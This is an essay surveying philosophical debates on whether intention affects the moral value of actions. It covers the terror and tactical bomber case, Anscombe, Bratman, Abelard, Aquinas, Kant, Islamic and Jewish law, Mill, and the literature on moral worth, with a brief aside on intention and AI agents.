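# Intention and the Value of Actions: Whether What We Do Depends on Why We Do It

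## The terms of the question: intention, means, end and side effect

An intention is what an agent aims at in acting. People routinely consider intentions when they judge one another. They forgive a bump from someone who stumbled but would be angry if the same bump were a shove, and most legal systems punish a planned killing more heavily than a careless one. Philosophers disagree about how much intentions should matter to these judgments. Some hold that a bad aim can make an act wrong even if the same movements, with the same results, would not have been wrong with a better aim. Others reply that the aim shows what kind of person is acting, while other facts determine whether the act is wrong. The disagreement arises in medicine, war and criminal law, and now also in artificial intelligence, because people ascribe goals to AI systems and have to decide what follows from that.

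Philosophers of mind use a similar word, "intentionality", for the much broader property of being about something, which mental states can have. A belief that Paris is in France is about Paris, and a fear of spiders is about spiders, though neither involves aiming to do anything. The moral question is about acting with an intention, which Millgram explains in *The Intention of Intention* (2026) with the everyday phrase "on purpose".

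Even this narrower notion takes three forms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009). Someone may intend on Friday to paint the fence on Saturday (intention for the future), buy paint with the intention of painting the fence (the intention with which she acts), and buy the paint intentionally (intentional action). Philosophers of action want to know what unites the three. The moral debate is mostly about the intention with which someone acts.

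### Knowing and aiming

T. M. Scanlon, in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, distinguishes a wide and a narrow sense of "intentionally". In the wide sense, a person does something intentionally if she is aware of doing it or realises that it will result from what she does. In the narrow sense, her intention is her reason for acting, so it includes only those things she realises she is doing that she takes to count in favour of acting.

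In *Moore on Intention and Volition*, Bratman uses an example from the philosopher Gilbert Harman to distinguish the two senses. A driver squeezes into a tight parking spot, knowing that she will scratch the car beside it. She scratches the car intentionally in the wide sense. But scratching it is no part of her reason for parking there, so she does not intend it in the narrow sense.

In the same scene, parking is the driver's end. Steering into the gap is her means, which she chooses because it leads to that end. The scratch is a side effect, a result that she foresees but does not aim at. People intend their means as well as their ends, so a person can intend something she dislikes, as a patient intends a painful injection. The driver's motive is the deeper concern that makes the end attractive to her. She may want that spot out of laziness, or out of devotion to a sick friend across the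 street. In *Intention*, a founding work of modern action theory, Anscombe (1957) treats motive as a wider notion than intention and points out that some motives involve no future goal. A man may kill in revenge for his brother's death, which is already in the past, or do someone a favour out of friendship.

### The two bombers

Much of the moral debate centers on an example of two imaginary pilots. In McMahan's version (*Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, 2009), both fight on the just side of a war and are trying to win it. Each makes the same movements and bombs the same kind of target, a military facility next to a children's hospital. Each raid destroys both buildings and kills the children.

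The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility because its loss will give his side a decisive military advantage. He knows the children will die. The terror bomber wants the children dead because their deaths will intimidate the enemy and push its government to surrender. The terror bomber targets the facility only because that is the best way to cause an explosion large enough to bring down the hospital.

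Both men, then, have victory as their end. For the tactical bomber, destroying the facility is the means and the children's deaths are a side effect. For the terror bomber, the deaths are a means. The blast at the facility is also a means for him, since he needs it to reach the hospital, but the enemy's loss of a military asset is a welcome side effect. This classification does not depend on how the men feel. The deaths would still be a means for the terror bomber even if he grieved for the children, and a side effect for the tactical bomber even if he were privately glad that they died. Nor does it depend on their motives, which the story leaves open. Both may fly out of love of country, hatred or ambition.

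The terminology for this case varies across the literature. Di Nucci notes in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* that the tactical bomber is often called the "strategic" bomber, that some writers prefer "precision" bombing, and that "strategic" occasionally describes terror bombing too. The details also vary. In the version from Bratman's 1987 book, which Di Nucci quotes, the terror bomber attacks a school and the other pilot attacks a munitions plant with a school beside it. The two pilots have different options, so a critic can say that the options, and not the intentions, explain why the raids seem morally different. McMahan's version removes this difference in options.

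### Telling a means from a side effect

If the two raids look exactly alike from the ground, something else must distinguish them. Anscombe starts from a question that one person might ask another, an approach that O'Brien calls "strikingly social" in *Actions and questions*. She proposes that an action is intentional when a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, the sense in which an answer gives a reason for acting. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" answers a "why" question, but it gives a cause rather than a reason for acting. A person can also refuse the question by saying that she did not know she was doing the thing or that the movement was involuntary. Answering "For no particular reason" does not refuse the question, so someone who doodles idly still doodles intentionally.

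The question applies to an action under some description, so one action can be intentional under one description and not under another. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention* gives the example of a person who intentionally throws a baseball and unintentionally breaks a window. Anscombe's own example is a man who moves his arm up and down to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's water supply, and fills the supply to poison the people inside. Each answer to "Why?" gives an intention in doing what the previous answer described. Thompson (1998), in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, explains that this series reverses the order of the man's planning, since a planner begins with the end and reasons back to what he must do with his hands.

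Now suppose a different man at the pump knows that the water is poisoned but says he did not care about that and was only doing his job. Anscombe puts this reply outside the range of answers that define intentional action, because it gives no reason for poisoning anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead says that he poisons the household intentionally without intending to, and Bratman likewise allows that his strategic bomber kills the children intentionally. Nobody in this dispute thinks the man is pumping in order to poison people. They disagree largely over the word "intentionally", which Anscombe uses in something close to Scanlon's narrow sense and the others use in his wide sense.

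The pilot or the pumper could lie, or deceive himself, about his reasons. Anscombe asks whether people can settle their intentions just by announcing them, and another of her remarks supplies a partial check. If a man is doing one thing in order to bring about another, he cannot calmly accept that the first will not lead to the second and carry on with the same intention. A terror bomber who learns that the hospital is empty tonight loses his reason for the raid, while a tactical bomber would fly anyway and may be relieved by the news.

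Bratman reaches a similar result from a different starting point. He regards intentions as parts of plans, with three roles. First, they give people further problems to solve, so someone who intends to fly home on Sunday has to work out how to reach the airport. Second, they rule out conflicting plans, so if she intends to meet a friend that afternoon, she cannot plan to take the afternoon limousine. Third, they lead her to keep track of whether she is succeeding, so if she misses the cab she planned to take at six, she will look for another. The scratch in the parking spot plays none of these roles in the driver's planning. Bratman remarks that if she missed the neighbouring car, she would not come back with sandpaper to scratch it.

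The two bombers differ on all three marks. The terror bomber has to work out how to kill the children, perhaps by finding out when the wards are full. He has to reject any plan that would empty the hospital beforehand, such as dropping leaflets to warn the staff. If the children survive the blast, he has failed so far and has reason to try again. The tactical bomber doesn't need to know when the wards are full, can welcome the leaflets if they do not endanger the mission, and has no reason to try again once the facility is destroyed. The story makes their movements in the actual raid identical, so the difference lies in what each man would do if circumstances changed.

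Di Nucci asks us to suppose that both pilots want victory and believe that destroying the facility and killing the children would each help to win the war. Their desires and beliefs then match, so it is hard to see why their intentions differ. Bratman's theory has an answer of a kind. He denies that intentions reduce to desires and beliefs, so each pilot's settled plan to win by one route is a further fact about him. Di Nucci also raises a moral question, which is why the terror bomber, if both routes were open, chose the one that relied on killing the children. Perhaps people condemn him for that choice.

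Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, argues that the tactical bomber decides on the children's deaths but does not intend them. The bomber has thought about the deaths, counted them as a strong reason against bombing, and decided to go ahead. A decision ends deliberation, and to end it properly a person has to accept the drawbacks that were holding him back. A father who chooses a job interview over collecting his child from school has to decide to leave the child waiting; if he merely predicted it, his mind would be only half made up. An intention guides later thought and action towards the purpose that the person gave the act while deliberating. The bomber is therefore answerable for the deaths as something he was willing to bring about, but they are not what he is trying to achieve.

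Bratman's marks appealed to computer scientists because they describe what an intention does and leave open what it is made of. In 1990 Cohen and Levesque built a logic of artificial agents on them, and one of its explicit conditions was that an agent need not intend all the side effects it expects. The AI systems at the centre of current debate are language models, programs that produce text, and increasingly take actions on computers, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Their makers train them rather than writing out their behaviour by hand, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the output matches examples or earns high scores. Many models also write out a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning before or between their actions, which an observer might take for an answer to Anscombe's question.

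### Four verdicts on the same raid

The question of whether intention "matters morally" combines several questions, and the bombers may differ on one but not another.

**Permissibility** is whether an agent may do an act. According to the doctrine of double effect, people may sometimes cause harm as a side effect that they may not cause as an end or a means, so the tactical bomber may drop his bombs and the terror bomber may not. Scanlon denies that the pilots' intentions make this difference. McMahan points out that "permissible" has several senses, since an act can be permissible relative to what the agent believes, to the evidence he has, or to the facts. Comparing the two pilots is useful partly because their beliefs, evidence and circumstances can all be the same.

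**Moral worth** is the credit an agent earns for doing the right thing for the right reason. Suppose the raid on the facility is justified. A tactical bomber who flies because the cause is just has a claim to this credit. One who flies for a promotion has a much weaker claim, although he too intends to destroy the facility. The terror bomber has no claim, even if he was permitted to drop the bombs.

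**Blame** is the fault that people assign to an agent for an act. Scanlon discusses Judith Jarvis Thomson's case of a doctor who gives a dying patient a lethal dose of painkiller and relishes the thought of being rid of him. Thomson finds a serious moral fault in the doctor but still thinks it is permissible for her to give the drug. A person could say the same of the terror bomber. Scanlon is less sure that the comparison holds, because people seem to be repelled by the doctor's ultimate end, and the two bombers have the same ultimate end. Blame also does not require an intention to harm. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* mentions the drunk driver who injures someone by accident. This is a familiar example of recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk of harm without aiming at the harm.

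**Expected consequences** are what the act is likely to lead to. In the story, these are the same for each pilot on a single raid, with the same buildings destroyed and the same children killed. But before the raid, or over a whole campaign, a commander who knew the pilots' intentions would expect different things from each of them. If the enemy moved the children to another town, only the pilot who intended to kill them would have reason to follow them.

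McMahan describes a commander who must choose between two pilots for a justified raid on a facility. The first would fly for the right reason but is incompetent and would probably miss or be shot down. The second is an excellent pilot and a terror bomber. McMahan thinks the second pilot would act impermissibly in dropping the bombs, but that the commander may still send him because the mission's success outweighs the wrong in the pilot's intention.

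## Theories on which deeds and methods have no value without a right intention

Peter Abelard, a philosopher and monk in twelfth-century France, argued in his *Ethics* that deeds are morally indifferent in themselves, and that whatever is good or bad in what a person does comes from the intention behind it. Thomas Aquinas and Immanuel Kant each accepted part of this claim, and Muslim, Jewish and Buddhist authorities have had to apply versions of it to everyday cases.

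### Abelard's hangmen

Abelard imagines two men who hang the same criminal, one out of zeal for justice and the other out of hatred left over from an old feud. Both carry out the same lawful punishment, but Abelard concludes that one acts well and the other badly. One man can also do the same thing twice with different intentions. *On Sin*, an excerpt from Abelard's *Ethics*, compares such a deed to the sentence "Socrates is seated", which goes from true to false when Socrates stands up, though the sentence itself stays the same. Likewise, people call the same deed good one day and bad the next because the intention has changed.

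Abelard's main argument is about luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Abelard* gives his example of two men who each have the money and the intention to build shelters for the poor. Thieves rob one before he can start, and the other builds. Abelard thinks it would be mad to rank the builder higher, because then rich men could become better people just by having more money. He also thinks ignorance matters. If twins who grew up apart, neither knowing that the other exists, meet, fall in love and marry, they have committed incest, but Abelard finds no fault in either.

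The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Abelard (1079—1142)* explains that Abelard also argues by elimination. He divides wrongdoing into an inclination to some vice, a desire, pleasure, voluntariness, consent to what one intends, and the outward deed. He then tries to show that every part except consent can be present where there is no fault, or absent where there is fault. A monk chained to a bed between two women may feel pleasure without consenting. A man who sleeps with another woman, believing she is his wife, has not sinned, while a man who arranges to meet a lover has committed adultery even if she never arrives. The encyclopedia adds that a misanthrope who believes death ends all pain, and gives to famine relief so that people will go on suffering, does something good but is not a good man.

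These cases are persuasive about credit and blame but much less so about the value of deeds. The robbed man may deserve as much credit as the builder, but the poor in his town are still sleeping outside, which is a reason to care whether the shelter gets built. Abelard answers that everything in the outside world happens by God's will or with his permission and is therefore good in some way. A reader who doesn't share that belief can accept that the two men have equal merit and still think the shelter matters.

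Abelard wanted intention to guide people's choices as well as judgments of what they had done. *Abelard's Intentionalist Ethics* (1995) describes how he reversed a common principle of his day, that people should intend something only if bringing it about would be good. He held instead that people should bring something about only if intending it would be good. To avoid circular reasoning, he then needs a way to tell good intentions from bad ones that does not rely on the goodness of the thing intended. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he uses the Golden Rule, by which an intention is right if it fits the rule of treating others as one would want to be treated.

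The hardest case for Abelard is the sincere persecutor. He says that the people who crucified Christ believing God required it were not at fault, and would have sinned by holding back. This got him into trouble with the Church. But he did not think their sincerity made them good. On the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, acting on an honest belief protects a person from fault, but the person is good only if their belief about what shows love of God and neighbour is also true. Goodness therefore depends partly on a standard outside the agent's mind.

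Abelard does not expect human judges to assess intentions, which they cannot see. He says that only God can judge sin and that earthly courts exist mostly to deter, so deeds and their consequences matter a great deal in those courts. He considers a woman who accidentally smothers her baby while trying to keep it warm. He believes she meant no harm, but he would punish her so that other poor mothers take more care.

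### Aquinas on stealing to give alms

Thomas Aquinas, writing in the following century, agreed that a bad intention can spoil a good deed but denied that a good intention can rescue a bad one. In his *Summa Theologiae* (New Advent's *Question 18. The good and evil of human acts, in general*), he says that an action has some goodness just by existing, but that its moral goodness depends on its object (the kind of thing the person is doing, such as taking what belongs to another), its circumstances (such as the time and place), and its end (the person's purpose). All three must be good for the action to be good, and a defect in any one makes it bad. Giving alms out of vanity is therefore bad because of its end, and stealing to give alms is bad because of its object. The Vatican's *In Brief*, a summary of current Catholic teaching, keeps the same three sources and adds that some acts are always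 wrong to choose.

In *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas also answers Abelard's problem of the circle. He says that the goodness an act takes from its end begins in the will and passes to the deed. The goodness it takes from its object and circumstances comes from reason, and the will becomes good partly by choosing an act that already has this second kind of goodness. So a person can ask whether an act is decent before asking why anyone would do it.

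For many ordinary acts, though, Aquinas comes close to Abelard's view. Picking up a straw or walking in the fields is neither good nor bad as a kind of act. But each time someone does such a thing deliberately, the act is good or bad depending on whether he has a proper end. (Something done without thinking, such as stroking one's beard, is not a moral act.) Aquinas even allows that one walk to church can be two moral acts, if a man sets out to show off but then continues in order to serve God.

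Aquinas also mostly agrees with Abelard about the robbed man. He holds that if someone's will is complete, so that he would act if he could, being unable to act does not reduce his reward. But he adds that a person who keeps at a project until it succeeds may have had a more lasting will than one who met an obstacle, and that doing a pleasant or painful thing can strengthen or weaken the will to do it. He also thinks foreseen consequences count, because a man who expects many evils to follow and goes ahead anyway shows a worse will than one who expects none.

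Aquinas and Abelard disagree less than their slogans suggest. A thief who steals to give alms intends the theft as well as the gift, and Aquinas says that a man sins by willing an evil act as well as by willing an evil end. Abelard would also condemn this thief, provided the thief believes that stealing is wrong, since he is then consenting to something he thinks God forbids. They disagree about a thief who sincerely and without negligence believes that he may steal for the poor. Aquinas still calls the theft a bad act. Abelard says that the man is not at fault, but that his false belief keeps him from being good.

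### Kant and Korsgaard on conditional value

Kant claims at the start of his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that nothing is good "without limitation" except a good will. Wood, in *The Good Will*, points out that this does not make the good will the only good thing. Kant lists others that are good only conditionally, including talents of the mind, qualities of temperament such as courage, power, wealth, health and happiness. They lose much of their value in someone who lacks a good will, and can even become bad. Kant's example is the coolness of a scoundrel, which makes him more dangerous and more repulsive. A good will keeps its full value even if bad luck prevents it from achieving anything, so Kant would agree with Abelard about the man whom thieves robbed.

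Kant's claim is more limited than readers often assume. Wood notes that Kant never says whether people should prefer a good will with terrible results to a bad will with excellent ones. Kant also never explicitly defines a good will, but he connects it with the principle of morality, which suggests that it is steadier than a person's aim on one occasion.

Alican (2022), in *What's So Good about the Good Will?*, objects that Kant reaches his conclusion too easily. Wills can be good, bad or neutral, and Kant picks out the good ones and says that they are good, which is true of good things of any kind. A will need not be good, just as a triangle need not be red. Defenders reply that "good will" is a technical term for a will that conforms to reason. Alican accepts that description but says that it only spells out what has been added to the plain idea of a will.

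This objection doesn't refute the scoundrel example, since courage can still make a bad man worse. It is more damaging to the claim that the good will is unique. "Courage in a good cause" also sounds good wherever it occurs, and it too combines something neutral with a good qualification. A Kantian would have to show that the cause gets its goodness from the will behind it, and the scoundrel example does not show that.

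Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that philosophers often confuse being good only on a condition with being good only as a means. The distinction between means and ends is about how people value things. They value a means for the sake of something else and an end for its own sake. The distinction between conditional and unconditional goods is about where the value comes from. So something can be an end and still be good only on a condition. Happiness is the standard example in Kant. People want it for itself, but he thinks it is good only when it goes with a good will.

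*Objective and Unconditioned Value*, by Langton, considers three ways in which the value of happiness might depend on a good will. Happiness might help a person to do her duty, a good person might deserve it, or a good person might make it valuable by choosing it as an end. Korsgaard favours the third answer, while Langton thinks Kant's own writing supports the second. If choice makes happiness valuable, then what a person aims at is a source of value. But if happiness is valuable because a good person deserves it, its value depends on her goodness, and happiness that comes to her by pure luck can also be good. So Kant, on Langton's reading, gives less support than he first appears to give to the idea that an intention gives value to the thing intended.

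### Intention as a working rule in religious law

Unlike philosophers, religious jurists could not be vague about exactly when a right intention is present, because believers wanted to know whether a prayer had counted or they had to say it again.

Islamic jurists start from a saying of the Prophet Muhammad that actions are only by intentions, which al-Bukhari placed first in his ninth-century collection. *Niyya* (intention) distinguishes worship from ordinary behaviour, since a person may go without food all day as a fast or because he feels ill. It also distinguishes acts of worship that look alike, such as a required prayer and a voluntary one.

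Muslims wash before they pray, and the schools of law disagree about whether this washing requires *niyya*, or intention. The Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali schools require it, but the Hanafi school does not. Under Hanafi law, someone who has washed the right parts of his body just to cool down may pray. The *Hidaya*, a twelfth-century Hanafi manual, explains that washing without the intention is not an act of devotion but still opens the way to prayer, because water cleans. A Muslim who has no water may wipe his face and hands with clean earth, but the Hanafis require an intention for this because earth does not clean by its nature. The philosopher and jurist Ibn Rushd, also called Averroes, thought the dispute arose because the washing resembles both pure worship, which everyone agrees needs an intention, and removing dirt, which everyone agrees does not.

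The rabbis argued over whether fulfilling a commandment requires *kavanah*, the directing of the mind. According to the Mishnah, a law code from about 200 CE, a man who passes a synagogue on the New Year and hears the ram's horn has fulfilled his duty to hear it only if he directed his heart to it. But the Talmud reports a ruling that a man whom Persians force to eat unleavened bread at Passover has fulfilled the commandment to eat it. Rava, a fourth-century rabbi, inferred that someone who blows the horn just to make music has done his duty too. The *Shulchan Aruch*, an influential sixteenth-century code, requires intention. Maimonides had earlier required it for the horn but not for the unleavened bread, and some commentators explained the difference by saying that a person who eats benefits from the food anyway.

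In an early Buddhist discourse, the Buddha says that by karma he means intention (*cetana*). Karma is action that shapes the doer's future, so on this view an intention affects what will happen to a person as well as what he deserves. Other early texts contrast this with the teaching of the Jains, whom they portray as giving most weight to bodily deeds. The Buddhist monastic code applies the idea to killing by expelling a monk who deliberately kills a person. A monk who kills a child by sitting on a seat without noticing the child under the cloth stays in the order, but he commits a lesser offence by failing to look first.

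### Mill's rescuer and the tyrant

John Stuart Mill rejected the idea that a deed needs a good motive to be right. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he says that a man who saves someone from drowning does what is right, whether he acts from duty or hopes to be paid, though his motive affects what others should think of him.

J. Llewelyn Davies, a clergyman, replied with the case of a tyrant whose enemy jumps into the sea to escape him. The tyrant pulls him out in order to torture him, and Davies said that this rescue is surely not right. Mill answered in a footnote that appeared only in the second edition. He agreed about the tyrant but said that the case concerned intention rather than motive. The intention is what the agent wills to do, and the motive is the feeling that makes him will it. The tyrant wills a rescue followed by torture, so pulling the man out is only the first step of a much worse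 act. Mill also wrote that "the morality of the action depends entirely upon the intention".

Mill sounds like Abelard here, but he was a utilitarian, who judged actions by their tendency to promote happiness. On his view, a plan to torture the drowning man matters because it changes what the agent is doing and what will probably follow. The hope of a reward does not, so long as the man is rescued and goes free. There is a difficulty with Mill's wording, though. The paid rescuer also has a further aim, so in the usual sense payment is as much a part of his intention as torture is of the tyrant's. The two aims differ because torture is terrible for the drowning man and payment does him no harm. And if the tyrant dies right after the rescue, his enemy also goes free. Abelard would still hold the tyrant fully guilty. Mill could say that the rescue was wrong given its likely consequences, but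 he would have to admit that it turned out very well.

### An apology, a gift, a medicine and a bridge

Whether a method needs a right intention depends a lot on the method. Suppose a man says "I'm sorry" only because his lawyer has told him that it will shorten his sentence. The woman he hurt may feel better for a while. If she finds out why he said it, she will probably feel that he never really apologised, because she wanted him to admit that he had wronged her and he was only reciting words. The admission is part of what makes an apology worth having, so here the intention is part of the method. (The words may still shorten his sentence.)

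A gift needs an intention too, but not necessarily a good one. Someone who forgets an umbrella on a train has not given it to the passenger who picks it up, but someone who hands it over for the other person to keep has made a gift, even if he only wants to look generous. The same is true of the prayers distinguished by *niyya*, since a vain man can intend to say the required prayer as clearly as a humble one. Showing that a deed needs some intention to be that deed therefore does not show that it needs the good intention Abelard and Kant had in mind.

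The giver's reasons can still matter to the person who receives the gift. Langton describes a man who values his wedding ring for its association with his marriage, rather than for its own sake or for its effects. A present, such as an umbrella, can also have this kind of value and may lose it if the recipient learns that the giver meant it as a bribe, even though the umbrella keeps off the rain as well as before.

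A medicine's instrumental value, by contrast, doesn't depend on intention. Langton points out that penicillin had instrumental value for thousands of years before anyone discovered what it could do, because a thing has that value through its effects, whether or not anyone intends them. Kant himself remarks that a doctor's recipe for curing a man and a poisoner's recipe for killing him are equally good at serving their purposes. Aquinas compares a deed that gets all its goodness from its end to a bitter medicinal drink, which is good only because it brings health. But this comparison counts against basing the drink's value on intention, because the value comes from the health the drink actually brings, and it would bring the same health to someone who swallowed it by mistake.

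A bridge will carry people whatever its builder intended. A mayor may build one to get his name on it, and an army may build one to invade the country across the river. Kant's idea of conditional value applies here, because a sound bridge is bad for the people on the far side while the army is crossing, much as a scoundrel's coolness is bad for his victims. After the war, villagers can use the same bridge to get to market. Its value has changed because different people are using it for different purposes, even though the builder's original intention is the same.

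## Doing the right thing for the right reason

A mayor who builds a bridge to get his name on it deserves less credit than one who builds it because villagers keep drowning at the ford, even if the bridges work equally well. This credit is the action's moral worth, which *Moral Worth* (Arpaly, 2002) distinguishes from how much good the action did.

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that people earn little or no credit for doing the right thing by accident, but they disagree about what makes it an accident.

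### The shopkeeper and the kind helper

Kant's shopkeeper charges every customer a fair price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. He does the right thing, but few people would praise him for it. Kant's philanthropist is a harder case, because he enjoys helping people. Kant says that his help has moral worth only once grief has deadened his feelings and he makes himself help anyway, out of duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy* explains that, for Kant, motives other than duty lead people to do their duty only by accident. Someone who acts only for his own happiness does his duty only when it happens to suit him.

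Many readers object that they would rather have a friend who helps them from affection than from duty. Kant's defenders reply that he allows a good person to feel as much affection as she likes, provided that duty would be a sufficient reason for her to act.

The shopkeeper is unreliable, since he would cheat if cheating paid, but Arpaly argues that this is not his only fault. She imagines a world in which an invisible hand makes the pursuit of profit reliably lead to right action. The shopkeeper would never cheat anyone there, but his honesty would still seem accidental. She compares him to a person who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read a very good novel. Both choose well, but for reasons that have nothing to do with what makes their choices good.

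### Herman and the art thieves

Barbara Herman defended a version of Kant's view in a 1981 paper, which course notes from Pomona College explain. She holds that an act has moral worth only if the agent cares that it is right, so that its rightness is no accident. The shopkeeper's honesty lacks moral worth because he would cheat his customers if he could get away with it. To show that sympathy has a similar weakness, Herman describes a kind man who wants to help someone struggling with a heavy load of stolen art. His sympathy would move him to help the thief just as it would anyone else.

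Herman does not require duty to be the only motive. She thinks it mostly limits other motives, as thrift does for someone buying a car. The buyer wants a car for her own reasons, and thrift rules out a more expensive one that is no better. Similarly, a person who cares about duty checks whether what she wants to do would be wrong and, if not, does it for whatever reason she already had. Duty can also move her to act by itself, whereas thrift never makes anyone buy something she does not want. A shopkeeper can therefore want profits and still deserve credit for charging fairly, as long as duty is his primary motive for doing so and would keep him honest when cheating was profitable.

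The Pomona notes object that a sympathetic man might also feel for the thief's victims. They add that a sense of duty can lead to harm too, since someone who believes she has a duty to send famine aid might send so much that she ruins the local farmers. One student in the class replied that a person who strongly wants to do right will at least work hard to find out what is right. This is a fair point in Herman's favour, though it helps only if the person is good at finding out.

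Arpaly's counterexample is Ron, an extremist who wants to do the right thing and does it. He believes that killing people is not generally wrong but that killing a fellow Jew is. He badly wants to kill Tamara, and he holds back only because she is Jewish and he wants to do what is right. He deserves no praise for this, because Tamara's ethnicity is not what makes it wrong to kill her. Herman offered her condition as a minimum requirement for moral worth, so she could agree that Ron deserves none. But she would then have to say what else he needs, and the obvious answer is that he should care about the right things.

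### Huckleberry Finn

Arpaly and Julia Markovits make that answer the whole account. They rely on a distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* draws between normative reasons, which count in favour of doing something, and motivating reasons, for which a person does it. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Markovits (2010) argues that an act has moral worth only if the agent does it for the right reasons. In a passage that Fearnley quotes, she says that agents do this when their motivating reasons coincide with the reasons that morally justify the act. Arpaly likewise thinks that the agent must respond to the features that make the act right, and adds that he need not realise they are moral features.

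Her main example is Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who helps Jim escape from slavery. Like everyone around him, Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Miss Watson, Jim's owner. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, finds none, and decides to report him. When the chance comes, he cannot go through with it, and he concludes that he is weak and might as well stay bad.

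Jonathan Bennett, another philosopher, takes Huck to be merely soft-hearted, in which case he did something good by luck. Arpaly instead calls him a good boy with imperfect knowledge. On the raft, Huck finds that Jim talks as he does, knows much the same things and shares his superstitions. He starts to treat Jim as a friend and even apologises to him, which would be unthinkable if he saw Jim as less than human. He never concludes that his society is wrong about slavery. But if he can't betray Jim because he has come to see him as a person, he is acting for the reason that makes helping Jim right.

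The shopkeeper and Ron both fail this test. The cheerful philanthropist passes if other people's needs move him, but Arpaly gives more credit for deeper concern. Someone who gives to charity on a whim, because the phone rang and her credit card was near the bed, earns very little credit. Arpaly also imagines Joseph Goebbels letting a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany at the end of a tiring day. Goebbels recorded attacks of compassion in his diaries and regarded them as weakness. Even if his reason were the same as Huck's, his compassion would be so shallow that he had to be tired to act on it, whereas Huck's concern for Jim is strong enough to override his convictions when he is wide awake.

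The art thieves example is a problem here too, because a man can respond today to the need that makes helping right and then help a burglar tomorrow. Critics therefore say that even his good deeds are only accidentally right. Coates (2021), in *Moral Worth and Accidentally Right Actions*, responds by appealing to conditional reasons. For example, a helper might treat a stranger's struggle with some boxes as a reason to carry them only if they belong to the stranger. Fearnley keeps the requirement that the agent act for the right reasons but adds a condition about what the agent would do in other circumstances.

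Markovits accepts that her account has a surprising consequence when combined with utilitarianism. If utilitarianism is true, an act is presumably right because it produces the most happiness overall, and hardly anyone who sits up with a sick child is thinking of that. Many people who seem to deserve credit for what they do might therefore deserve none. She takes this to be an objection to utilitarianism, though a utilitarian could just as well take it to be an objection to her account.

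### Knowing that it is right

People who don't know what to do sometimes ask someone wiser. In *Praise without Perfection*, Sliwa (2015) argues that this sensible practice poses a serious problem for accounts like Arpaly's. Someone who follows good moral advice may know that she is doing the right thing without understanding what makes it right, yet it seems harsh to deny her credit.

In *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge* (2016), Sliwa proposes that a right act has moral worth if and only if the agent acts from a concern to do what is right and from knowledge that the act is right. A well-meaning person who guesses correctly lacks this knowledge, since she was only lucky. The shopkeeper may know that his prices are fair, but he does not charge them for that reason. Ron's belief that he should spare Tamara is true, but it rests on a racist falsehood and so hardly counts as knowledge. Huck does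 not know that his act is right, since he thinks he is doing wrong.

*Moral Worth in Gettier Cases* (Sinhababu 2024) offers a counterexample. In a Gettier case, someone has a true and well-supported belief that isn't knowledge because luck made it true, as when a person reads the correct time from a stopped clock. Here, William has lent Ava a weapon and is pounding furiously on her door to get it back. Ava texts her rabbi to ask whether returning it would be right, and he replies "No". A thief then steals the rabbi's phone. William goes on to Beth, who has another of his weapons, and she texts the rabbi the same question. The thief flips a coin and replies "No". Both women keep the weapons, for the same reasons and on what seems to be the same authority.

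Only Ava knows that she is doing right, so on Sliwa's account her refusal has more moral worth than Beth's. Sinhababu thinks the two refusals plainly have equal worth, since a thief in another part of town can't change how much moral credit a woman deserves. Sliwa can say that Beth still earns credit for seeking good advice, which she does know to be right. Sinhababu agrees, but he is objecting to how Sliwa judges the refusal itself. Sliwa also can't easily discount advice for both women, because she accepts that people can gain moral knowledge from it. Ava was lucky too, since she would have depended on the coin if the thief had come a little earlier.

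The example is persuasive if moral worth depends on what an act shows about the person, because Beth's thoughts and conduct are as good as Ava's. It is weaker if moral worth is credit for an achievement. A student whose faulty calculator happens to display the right answer has worked as hard as her neighbour, but a strict examiner could say that only the neighbour solved the problem.

In *Moral Worth and Knowing How to Respond to Reasons*, Cunningham seeks a position between the right-reasons view and the view based on concern for rightness. He objects that the first gives credit to people who make grave moral mistakes and that the second is too restrictive. Cunningham requires the agent to know how to respond to the reasons she has, and people can know how to do something without being able to describe it correctly. A person can therefore earn credit even if she would deny that her act was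 right, so Huck can earn it too. Sinhababu argues that Ava and Beth are a problem for this view as well, since Beth lacks the relevant knowledge.

### Whether caring about rightness is a fetish

In *Trying to Act Rightly*, Johnson King (2018) returns to Kant's idea and makes intention central to it. She argues that people are praiseworthy for acting rightly only if they were trying to. By her definition, trying to act rightly involves wanting to do the right thing for its own sake, thinking about what it is, and doing it because it is right. This fits Anscombe's observation that an act can be intentional under one description and not under another. Huck intentionally protects Jim but does not intentionally do the right thing, because he believes he is doing wrong.

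Michael Smith wrote in 1994 that common sense regards being motivated to do what is right as such as "a fetish or moral vice". He thought a good person cares about honesty, justice and other people's welfare rather than about rightness itself. Bernard Williams had earlier discussed a man who can save only one of several people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams said that if the man saves her because she is his wife and because morality permits it in such situations, he has "one thought too many", and that she might have hoped he would save her simply because she is his wife.

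Johnson King replies that Smith's supporters use unfair comparisons. They compare someone who cares about rightness but has false beliefs and acts badly with someone who cares about something like fairness, has true beliefs and acts well. But people who care about fairness can be mistaken about it too. A father who sincerely wants to be fair may adopt an unfair rule for sharing toys, and parents who want a just punishment may wrongly smack a child for drawing on the walls. An act's fairness also depends on further facts, perhaps that the act divides benefits and burdens on reasonable grounds, and those grounds need explaining in turn. She sees no reason why caring about fairness should be admirable if caring about rightness, one level up, is not.

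This is a good reply to Smith, but it doesn't fully answer Williams. Fairness is about as abstract as rightness, so it is hard to praise concern for one and mock concern for the other. But in Williams's example, the man cares about his wife, who is a particular person. Johnson King can say that he may love her and also care about acting rightly. Herman's idea of duty as a limit suggests how he can do both, since he need not think about duty while he is pulling her out of the water.

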